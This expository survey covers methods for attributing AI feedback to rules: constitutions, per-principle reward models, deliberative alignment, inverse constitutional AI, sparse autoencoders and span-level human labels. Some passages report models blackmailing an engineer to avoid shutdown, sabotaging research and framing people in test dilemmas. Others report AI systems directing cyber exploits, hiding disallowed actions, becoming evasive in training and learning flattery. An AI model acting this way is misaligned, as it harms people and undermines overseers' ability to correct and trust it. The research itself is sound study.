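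Two of the study's reward models, each with 175 billion parameters, learned from the same questions and pairs of replies. Only the constitution used to judge the replies differed, so any difference between the two models must come from it. A third model applied the broad principle to 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

The researchers tested the reward models on nine sets of about a thousand questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. On some traits, the broad principle did nearly as well as the specific ones. It did worst on self-identity, where its reward model favored the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only loosely connected to the good of humanity. The broad principle also seemed to work only in the largest model, while a 52-billion-parameter model could recognize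 some of the simpler traits when given specific principles.

The specific constitution had a different weakness. As its reward models grew larger, they got better at spotting the five traits but worse at recognizing ordinary harmful content. The broad principle, which like Sparrow's general rule covered faults that nobody had listed, did better on that content. With the wider set of questions, it even outperformed a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

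For rule attribution, though, a single broad principle is little more informative than a thumbs-down, because every verdict falls under the same rule and naming it doesn't identify the fault. The feedback model also has to interpret the rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the model will draw on its training data to do this, so its interpretation may favor the perspectives best represented there, and that such a bias is hard to detect before release. Two feedback models could apply the same principle and reach different verdicts on whether a dosage caveat protects users or patronizes them.

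Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants on the broad principle. When they also trained the reward model on human comparisons of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the assistant nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained with the ordinary constitution. Without those comparisons, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it typically said it was not designed to advise on such questions and recommended human experts.

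Training targeted statements such as those expressing a desire for power, but both assistants also learned something broader, apparently to state no preferences at all. When asked whether they would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", they answered no, as they did for nearly all statements about personality, politics, religion and ethics. Their longer replies show that they were declining to express any view rather than disagreeing with the statements. This rule looks too broad, although some developers would welcome neutrality on immigration.

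### A separate reward model for each principle

The averaging in the ibuprofen example happens because one network learns from verdicts under every principle. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate reward model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of replies on one principle at a time and was told to ignore their other qualities. For the two ibuprofen replies, one reward model would strongly favor the reply with the caveat, another would strongly favor the reply without the false claim, and a developer could read both scores.

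Williams combined the scores into one reward and trained several small models on it. Across 4,238 human judgments, people preferred the resulting version of Llama-2-7B by a large margin to one trained with a single reward model and Anthropic's principles. When Williams built the separate reward models from GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, the trained model was as good as the single-reward version. Narrow questions were apparently easy enough for a much weaker model to learn. However, the advantage shrank as the trained models got larger, and the largest had only 7 billion parameters, so the benefit for current assistants is uncertain.

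Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, including a weighted sum, the median and the lowest score, and the choice made no detectable difference. Later studies of gates and grouped criteria found large differences. Williams compared the trained results only on GPT-2-medium, which may have been too weak to exploit the flaws of a particular formula.

The most useful result for attribution came when Williams fitted the weights to choices people had made in an existing dataset. Only the reward model for sycophancy, or flattery, got a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more flattering reply. A single reward model trained on those choices would have learned to favor flattery, but the preference would have been hidden. With separate models, a developer can see the preference and set its weight to zero or reverse it. Williams found that doing this slightly lowered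 agreement with the human choices, as expected if the choices themselves are the problem.

Separate reward models preserve the reasons for a judgment only until Williams adds up their scores. After that, the assistant again trains on one number for the whole reply.

### Putting the rule into the training text

Another approach puts the reason into the text the assistant learns to write. OpenAI did this in *deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for models that reason in writing before they answer. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and then answers. A judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning and the answer, so the model has to learn the policy well enough to recall it. Finally, the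 developer applies reinforcement learning, using a judge that scores answers against the policy.

For the ibuprofen question, the training text might include "I am giving a dose, so I need to add a caveat" just before an answer that gives the dose with a caveat. A model that had learned never to state a dose, or to avoid the opening "Quick answer:", would assign this text a low probability. The sentence serves as a contrast example by connecting the caveat to the dose. The reinforcement learning stage again scores the answer as a whole, but by then the model has already learned to look for the relevant rule.

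Training on a written constitution may not replace what a model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behavior in reasoning models to the base model, the network before this training.

### Good behavior with and without reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether reasons matter. It uses fictional dilemmas in which an assistant can reach its goal by unethical means. In one, the assistant learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail the engineer. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of the tests on average.

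The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The researchers generated tens of thousands of these and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined the unethical option. They then produced another version of the examples using temporary instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about ethics, be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training, so only their effect on the responses remained.

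| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma rather than the assistant. The user asks for advice about a situation in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. Training on these answers matched the best result from training on similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

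Training on advice also carried over better to situations unlike the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misbehavior in an older version of those audits. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the dilemmas.

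The argument for giving reasons is that good behavior alone is consistent with too many rules. An assistant that doesn't blackmail the engineer may be following a rule against coercion, but it may also be ignoring personal emails or just finishing its assigned task. The last two explanations are less plausible if it writes that using the affair as leverage would violate the engineer's privacy and evade legitimate oversight. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this argument, because the assistant declined the unethical option in both sets of examples.

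However, the experiment changed more than the reasons, because the temporary instructions encouraged the assistant to object openly and leave final decisions to people. It may therefore have learned better alternatives to blackmail as well as better arguments against it. The quality of the response also mattered a great deal. To produce the advice examples, Claude first drafted an answer under an instruction to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant section in view. When the examples weren't rewritten, the trained model still took the unethical option 19% of the time, barely better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues don't establish which part of the rewrite made the difference.

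A model could also improve by learning to recognize an odd dilemma as a test of its ethics instead of a story to play along with. Sonnet 4 seems to have treated the dilemmas partly as fiction, since it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools for taking action. The researchers believe that outside such chats, it fell back on what it had learned about AI from its original training data, including science fiction.

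This is the reverse of an overbroad rule. The model had learned to behave well, but its good behavior depended partly on harmless features of the training examples, such as the name Claude and the chat format. Explaining why blackmail is wrong may not make clear that the rule also applies when the assistant has a different name.

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well and explain their decisions. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the texts were not written to address blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Yet the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. They had learned what the constitution says about Claude without fully applying it to themselves,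 and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

### How far the lesson carries

Lindsey (2026) gives a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post from the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models. The post says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

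The two accounts are compatible on one point, since training on similar dilemmas generalized poorly in the May experiments. But by the December assessment, Anthropic had been using the better methods for about a year, on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward, so teaching reasons evidently hasn't solved the problem. The assessment describes Anthropic's general experience and doesn't compare models trained with and without reasons, so it doesn't show that teaching them is useless. The experiments that make this comparison favor teaching reasons, but they used older models and few tests.

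Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating. An assistant could learn from the constitution why false claims are wrong, then learn to make them anyway because a careless judge rewarded thousands of confident false claims.

An explanation the model writes afterward also doesn't prove which rule it followed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If it adds a caveat to a reply about ibuprofen and cites the dosage rule, that rule may not be what produced the caveat. The interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

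## Can the rules behind unexplained verdicts be worked out afterwards?

Constitutional AI uses a list of principles to produce verdicts. Many developers instead have a large collection of human choices between replies, with no record of why people made them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to recover a list of principles from such choices. The method, ICAI, has a language model guess reasons for the choices and then tests the guesses against the data.

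### Guessing reasons and testing them

ICAI works on pairs of replies in which a person preferred one to the other. It looks for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

agreement( p₀, p_M(c) )

where p₀ stands for the choices people made and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two coincide. The search has five steps:

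1. A language model reads a pair and the person's choice, and proposes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program clusters proposals with similar meanings.
3. It picks one proposal at random from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each surviving principle to every pair and records which reply the principle favors, or that the principle isn't relevant.
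5. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong, and the top n form the constitution.

The last two steps matter most because the first produces only guesses. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering, agreement fell on every dataset they tried, and it was no better than chance on data that went against the model's own preferences.

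### How a wrong reason passes the test

Suppose one person compares 100 pairs of replies to questions about ibuprofen. In 40 pairs only one reply has a dosage caveat, in 30 only one makes a false claim, and in 30 only one is condescending. The person always picks the reply without the fault and pays no attention to length. But the better reply also tends to be the more detailed one, since a caveat or a careful explanation takes up space. This is true of 36 of the caveat pairs, 20 of the false-claim pairs and 18 of the condescension pairs. ICAI would score four proposed principles as follows:

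| Proposed principle | Relevant pairs | Correct | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select the more detailed reply | 100 | 74 | 26 | +48 |
| Select the reply with a dosage caveat | 40 | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| Select the reply without false claims | 30 | 30 | 0 | +30 |
| Select the reply that doesn't talk down to the user | 30 | 30 | 0 | +30 |

The top-ranked principle is one the person never used, and it conflicts with the developer's fourth rule, against unnecessary length. It ranks first because it applies to every pair, while each real rule applies to fewer than half. A longer constitution would include the real rules too, but the false one would still rank first.

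Only the 26 pairs in which the less detailed reply won are evidence against the false principle. If the more detailed reply had won every time, the principle would have predicted all 100 choices, and the real rules could not have been identified.

Something similar seems to happen with real data. Findeis and colleagues used three collections of human choices: AlpacaEval (replies to instructions), Chatbot Arena (comparisons of models by members of the public) and PRISM (conversations about values and controversial topics). Some constitutions derived from AlpacaEval included rules favoring verbose or redundant replies, although the researchers doubt that anybody consciously followed such a rule. Choosing the reply that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM.

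Findeis and colleagues state that a principle can predict choices well without having caused them. They still consider such findings useful as warnings, because a reward model trained on the same choices may learn the same unintended principle. However, a constitution without harmful principles does not show that the data contains none, because the method may have missed some.

### Recovering rules that are already known

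Findeis and colleagues checked the method on choices that followed known rules. They built small datasets of 30 pairs, each dataset generated from three rules. The rules for one dataset were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream. The recovered constitutions often closely resembled the real rules.

A harder test reversed the human choices in AlpacaEval. Without a constitution, a language model agreed with 34% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from a separate half of the data, it agreed with 61%, so the constitution contained information about the choices. On the original choices, a constitution gave no such improvement, because the model already agreed with most of them. High agreement on ordinary data may therefore come from the model's own preferences rather than the constitution.

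Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, directly compared the recovered principles with the true ones. They took five principles from the original Constitutional AI paper and 150 rejected replies from Anthropic's harmlessness data. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to follow one of the principles, and the rewrite counted as the preferred reply. ICAI received 100 of these pairs, and the other 50 were the test set.

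They also tried two refinements. In the first, they asked the model for more general principles and kept the most typical proposal in each cluster instead of a random one. This was meant to avoid narrow principles such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. In the second, they grouped pairs whose replies differed in similar ways, then asked for a principle that explained three pairs at once.

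| Constitution | Test choices reproduced | Similarity to the true principles, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True principles | not reported | 5.8 |
| Original ICAI | 92% | 5.0 |
| First refinement | 94% | 5.0 |
| Second refinement | 93% | 5.4 |
| Unrelated rules, such as preferring cats | 62.5% | 2.2 |

The recovered lists were much more similar to the true principles than the unrelated rules were, but the version that reproduced the most choices was not the most similar. The differences between the three versions are too small to mean much, since a single test pair accounts for two percentage points. The similarity scores are also rough. A language model assigned them, and it gave the true list only 5.8 when comparing it with itself.

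These pairs were unusually easy because each rewrite followed one stated principle. On Anthropic's real harmlessness data, the original method's recovered constitution reproduced 60.65% of choices, and the refinements did no better. The unrelated rules, about pets and ice cream, reproduced 56.6%, only about four points less.

Henneking and Beger got a better result from more detailed labels in another dataset, where each reply had a rating from 1 to 5. Showing these ratings to the model that proposed the principles, with no other change to the method, raised the share of choices reproduced from 73.8% to 76.8%.

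### A list of principles doesn't settle a choice

Even a correct list of principles leaves open what to do when they conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the process into three roles. The *discoverer* model proposes principles. The *annotator* model decides which reply, if any, each principle favors. The *executor* turns those votes, or the text of the principles, into a final choice.

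Suppose one reply is "Take 200 to 400 mg with food, but not if you have had an ulcer. It works within seconds" and the other is "Take 400 mg." The caveat rule favors the first, the rules on false claims and length favor the second, and the rule on condescension doesn't apply. A majority vote picks the second. An executor that follows whichever applicable rule has been most accurate so far might pick the first. A language-model judge that reads all four rules could pick either, and its choice wouldn't show how it weighed them.

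Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, for 18 combinations of model and dataset. Each constitution had 30 principles. They also tested a refinement called ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones after showing the discoverer some pairs that the principle got right and some that it got wrong. The rewritten principles often include exceptions, for example, preferring specific detail unless the user asked for brevity.

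| Executor | Unseen choices reproduced, ICAI | Unseen choices reproduced, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Guessing would reproduce 50% of the choices, and the best combination still got more than a third wrong. Refinement raised the judge's accuracy by one point, which is within the margin of error, and the majority vote's by about four. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge had been using its own criteria where the principles were vague. If so, some of its accuracy came from those criteria rather than from the constitution.

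Some of the discovered principles also fitted chance patterns in the training data. The majority vote with the original principles reproduced 69.5% of the choices used to select those principles but only 60.7% of new ones. The 23 candidate rules carried the same risk, because a bad rule set could match a small sample by luck.

With the same principles, the judge and the majority vote made the same choice in only 73% of comparisons, or 78% after refinement. So for about a quarter of the pairs, the verdict depended on which executor applied the constitution.

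A decision tree might seem a good replacement for the judge, since a person can read it as a flowchart. But Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart is a very inefficient way to express a majority vote. Let d be an odd number of principles, each of which votes for one of two replies. A branch that ends in "choose reply 1" must have checked at least (d + 1)/2 votes for reply 1, because otherwise the unchecked votes could reverse the result. That leaves at most (d − 1)/2 votes unchecked, so the branch covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns of votes. Reply 1 wins in 2^(d−1) patterns, and covering them all takes at least

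2^(d−1) / 2^((d−1)/2) = 2^((d−1)/2)

branches. With 29 principles, that is 16,384. A tree small enough to read has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest, which may be why the single tree did worst.

The annotator introduces more variation. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which reply it favored 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with the refined ones. One model agreed with itself on repeated runs only 81% of the time, so the larger part of the disagreement appears even without a change of model. Clifford and colleagues reasonably attribute a substantial part of the disagreement between models to different readings of the text.

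Different models can also derive quite different constitutions from the same data. On PRISM, a constitution from DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of unseen choices and one from GPT-4o-mini reproduced 66.0%. The first favored replies that express understanding of the user's concern or fully adopt a character's traits. The second favored replies that invite the user to elaborate, give practical advice about cash flow, or avoid mentioning past recipe failures. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But one such case is enough to show that you can't tell from a good score which principles people used. Findeis and colleagues connect this to the *Rashomon effect* in statistics, in which very different models explain the same data about equally well.

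### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from differences between the replies instead of guesses about reasons. A language model first converts each reply into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one reply's embedding from the other's describes numerically how they differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

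A *sparse autoencoder* makes that description readable. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few features in a fixed set. Movva and colleagues used 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then examined five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept a description only if it also predicted the feature's strength on 300 other pairs.

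These steps don't use people's choices, so a developer can run them before paying for labels to see what the dataset can measure. If both ibuprofen replies in every pair have a caveat, the choices can't show whether people care about caveats.

The choices enter in the last step, which estimates how each feature relates to them:

P(reply 1 preferred) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

Here z measures how much more strongly reply 1 has the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. A positive β means that when two replies are equally long, people tend to prefer the one with more of the feature. Controlling for length would remove much of the false preference for detail in the invented example. It wouldn't remove a false preference for another feature that accompanies caveats, such as a formal tone, unless the researcher thought to control for that too.

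Across five datasets, the readable features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model and 0.5 for guessing. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's older feedback data. In Chatbot Arena, formatting such as headings and lists raised a reply's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest refusals, they found that people had usually chosen an unsafe answer over a proper refusal.

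Using that finding, the researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities didn't suffer. The researchers didn't need to know why any particular visitor had voted against a refusal, because the pattern was undesirable whatever the reason.

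Movva and colleagues compared their sparse autoencoder method with ICAI on five datasets, taking the ten leading features or principles from each. Of the 50 sparse autoencoder features, 43 helped predict choices to a statistically significant degree, compared with 28 of the 50 ICAI principles. ICAI tended to find broader principles and missed the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. However, the comparison tests only whether a feature or principle helps predict choices, and the false preference for detail would pass that test too.

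Movva and colleagues found an example of this risk in a dataset called Community Alignment, where replies that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. After reading examples, they concluded that the replies had brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. Raters probably objected to the irrelevance rather than the subject, since 75% of them placed themselves on the political left or in the center. But a reward model could learn a spurious rule against mentioning sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

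### From a pattern in the data to the reason for one verdict

A pattern can be real and still not explain a particular choice. Findeis and colleagues found that when only one of two AlpacaEval replies had a numbered list, people chose that reply about 73% of the time. Suppose the replies with lists were otherwise no better or worse than their rivals, and the list never counted against them. Without it, they would have won 50 times in 100, so the list accounts for 23 of the 73 wins. The other 50 had other causes, and the data don't show which wins are which. Someone who cited the list to explain a single win would therefore be wrong about two times in three, even if the rule about lists is correct.

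The rule may also not hold for the person who gave the verdict. Raters in Community Alignment usually chose replies with lists over replies in paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs.

The alternative is to have a language model read the reply and guess the reason, but the guess can be wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user typed the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two replies politely asked for clarification. The rater preferred one, explaining in writing that the other's request to rephrase "in English" seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that the rater valued completeness, because the preferred reply was longer and named the words it didn't recognize.

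Bell and colleagues built a constitution partly from such written explanations, and 41 of 51 people preferred it to one from ICAI for their own use. This doesn't show that written reasons produce better principles, because half of the new constitution came from a survey about the values AI should follow. In all 70 comments where people said they valued safety, ethics or fairness, they favored the new constitution, and these themes were much more common in the survey than in the explanations. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no clear preference for either source.

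Researchers can't check a guess about why someone gave a negative verdict unless they know the real reason, and often they don't. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the language model Gemini 3 Flash sorted 283 downvoted comments that an AI reviewer had made on papers. The largest category was false positives, in which the reviewer had criticized something that wasn't wrong. The researchers read 26 of the comments and agreed with the model's classification of 23. This supports the model's classifications of what was wrong with the comments, but the researchers acknowledge that they never observed why users had downvoted them. A user might have downvoted a mistaken comment because it was rude, for example.

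Raters wrote explanations for part of Community Alignment, and Movva and colleagues kept these out of their method so they could test its features against them. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation matched any of the roughly four active features. It did in 60.4% of cases, compared with a chance rate of 33.3%, measured with four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore capture much of what people mention, though about 40% of explanations matched none of the active features. The explanations are also an imperfect standard, since many were brief and people are often poor at describing their own reasoning.

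The test is also more lenient than rule attribution, because a match with any one of the four features counted as a success. If the ibuprofen replies differed in caveats, length, tone and formatting, and the user had written "no safety warning", the method would have passed by listing the caveat among the four, without having to pick it as the reason.

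## What do finer labels cost, and when are they worth it?

Nobody has to guess a rater's reason afterwards if the rater gives it at the time. But a more detailed label takes more work, and the rater may name the wrong fault or leave one out. Suppose a rater rejects this reply to the ibuprofen question: "Take 400 mg, obviously. It works within seconds." The rater could record the rejection in five ways:

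| Label | Example | What the developer learns | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Thumbs-down | Something displeased the rater | Form an overall impression |
| Verdict with a reason | "No safety warning" | One fault the rater noticed | Put the objection into words |
| Named-rule checks | Caveat, accuracy and tone: broken. Length: fine | The status of every listed rule | Consider every rule, including those of no interest to the rater |
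| Marked spans | "obviously" highlighted as rude | Where a fault is and what kind it is | Find the words at fault |
| Rewrite | "Take 200 to 400 mg with food, but not if you have had an ulcer." | What an acceptable reply looks like | Know the right answer and write it |

A label lower in the table isn't always more informative. Highlighting "obviously" doesn't identify the missing caveat, and the rewrite fixes three faults without showing which mattered most.

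### Highlighting what a rater dislikes

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) measured how much time highlighting adds to an ordinary comparison. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds it took to choose the better answer without highlighting.

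The annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages in 277 answers, and only 145 liked ones. The researchers then had the original model fix the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each fix produced a training pair, with the new version as the preferred answer and the previous version as the rejected one. For the ibuprofen reply, one pair might differ only in the word "obviously" and the next only in the false claim.

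People then compared answers from models trained in different ways. The results use the Elo rating system from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

| Training data | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Fully rewritten answers, to imitate | 1377 |
| Choices between two original answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with one fix | 1525 |
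| Original answer and the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Successive versions, 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Successive versions, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The best model is rated 169 Elo points above the one trained on ordinary choices, so it should win about 73% of comparisons between them (on the standard scale, the expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))). But these ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons. Another 2,898 comparisons by an automated judge gave a gap of 253 points, with a narrower interval of 207 to 291.

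The larger number of training pairs explains little of the gain, since cutting them from 1,303 to 277 lowered the result by only 14 points. The rewriting could explain more, and some of that improvement may come from the model's own ability to edit, because CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test a version in which the model revised its answers without human highlights. They also used a small model and don't know whether the method would improve a frontier one.

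### When the extra time is small

Highlighting added only 36 seconds because the annotators had already spent about seven minutes on each pair, reading a demanding question and two long answers. By the time they chose between the answers, they had probably noticed most of what they disliked. A user who clicks thumbs-down spends perhaps a second on it. Another 36 seconds would take many times the effort, and users seldom click even now. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest letting users highlight passages instead of clicking a thumb, but they haven't tried it.

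Paying raters to explain their judgments can also be expensive. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items in each of two datasets, taking about 56 seconds per judgment, and explained their reasoning aloud afterwards. These explanations were the most informative data collected and by far the most expensive. A log of what each person did on the screen cost nothing extra but helped least in simulating that person's judgments.

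*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) timed six physicians on a task close to the ibuprofen example. They rated 300 answers to real patients' questions for correctness, relevance and whether the answers explained the risks. Rating an answer as a whole took an average of 239 seconds, while rating up to six of its sentences one by one took 460.

The researchers found that rating three sentences per answer gave much the same results as rating six, at about half the cost, which is roughly the cost of a whole-answer rating. Rating only three works for estimating how good a set of answers is, but less well for finding the fault in one of them. If one sentence in six is false, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

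### Why raters highlight different faults

A detailed label is only worth collecting if it is right, and agreement between raters is one sign that it is. CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators label the same 100 items. Agreement on which answer was better was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, but agreement on the exact passages to mark and the reasons for marking them was negligible.

The researchers argue that this doesn't mean the annotators disagreed. Nobody asked them to find every fault, so one annotator could leave out a passage that another had marked and still accept the criticism if asked. For example, if an answer has twelve faults that two raters would both recognize when pointed out, and each rater marks four at random, on average only 4 × 4/12, or about 1.3, of each rater's marks will match the other's. The raters would appear to disagree about most of their marks even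 though they agree on all twelve faults.

A question about a named rule removes this source of disagreement, because both raters have to consider the same fault. This may be why Sparrow's raters agreed more on specific rules than on general harm. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, found both patterns in the same labels. Their workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed for 92% of sentences on whether the sentence contained a factual error, for 83% of shorter segments on whether the segment was irrelevant or repetitive, and for 85% of answers on whether the answer was complete. (These are raw percentages, which include agreement by chance.)

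The two kinds of label therefore support different conclusions. A highlight is good evidence that the rater disliked the passage, but a missing highlight, like a missing thumbs-down, isn't good evidence of approval. If a rater answers "no" to "Is this reply condescending?", the reply can serve as a contrast example on that point. But a rater may answer "yes" to a question about length without having minded the length. Rule-level labels are easier to repeat, while highlights may be closer to what the rater cared about. CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation is also untested, because they didn't ask annotators whether each other's highlights were fair.

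Narrower questions don't always improve agreement. Bologna and colleagues compared the physicians' agreement on whole answers and on single sentences, using a version of kappa:

| Question | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Is it relevant? | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Does it explain the risks? | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings, and the 0.24 is for a yes/no version of the whole-answer rating. The physicians could check factual claims one sentence at a time, but relevance depends on how the sentences fit together. For the ibuprofen rules, this suggests asking about false claims in each sentence and about excess length only for the whole reply.

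Agreement about risks was poor either way. Bologna and colleagues suggest that risks are hard to rate because the rater has to notice missing information. The same problem would affect the caveat rule. A more concrete question, such as "Does the reply warn people who have had an ulcer?", might work better, though the study didn't test one.

### Early results from finer labels

Wu and colleagues ran one of the first full tests of whether models learn more from detailed human labels. They used T5-large, which is tiny by current standards, to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. The detailed labels marked each irrelevant, false or missing piece of information in one answer. The simpler labels recorded which answer was better in each of the six possible pairs among four answers. Either task took about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65, whereas writing an answer from scratch took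 about 15 minutes. Detailed labels therefore cost about the same as six comparisons, though a single comparison would presumably have cost less.

The researchers trained a reward model for each of the three kinds of error. During later training, the assistant received the factual reward at the end of each sentence:

reward = w × R

where R is +1 if the reward model finds no factual error in the sentence and −1 if it finds one, and the weight w was 0.5. A similar reward for relevance came after each shorter segment, and a single reward for completeness came at the end. For the ibuprofen reply, "It works within seconds" would earn −0.5 right where the false claim ends. GRPO, by contrast, spreads one advantage over the whole reply.

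In human evaluation, the resulting model made fewer errors of all three kinds than one trained on the comparisons. Training on the comparisons made the model more accurate, but it also made it produce more irrelevant and repetitive text than before. The rule-by-rule rewards avoided this because relevance had its own score.

Overall preferences were much closer. On 200 questions, people preferred the model trained on detailed labels 61 times (30.5%) and the other model 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance. People who judge the whole answer may not care much about fewer marked errors, or they may care about qualities outside the three categories.

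The completeness reward model predicted which of two answers was more complete 70.9% of the time, while the overall reward model predicted people's preferences only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that specific judgments are less ambiguous. But a program generated the completeness comparisons from the workers' corrections, and these comparisons may have been more consistent than people's judgments.

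The system also needed all three scores. Without the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the model copied large parts of the source passages.

### Letting raters choose the criteria

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) reduced the need for a fixed list of criteria by letting annotators write their own. Annotators watched videos of two attempts at a task and compared them on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or care. In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the gripper instead, which is unhygienic, while another might use the spatula but drop the toast. A single overall preference between the two would not show this trade-off.

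For the toast task, annotators named the criteria themselves. They compared 295 pairs and made more than 1,477 judgments under 41 names. A single reward model learned from all the judgments because it took each criterion's name as text input, so it could treat "fast" and "speed" as similar. The robot then learned from a separate score for each criterion instead of their sum.

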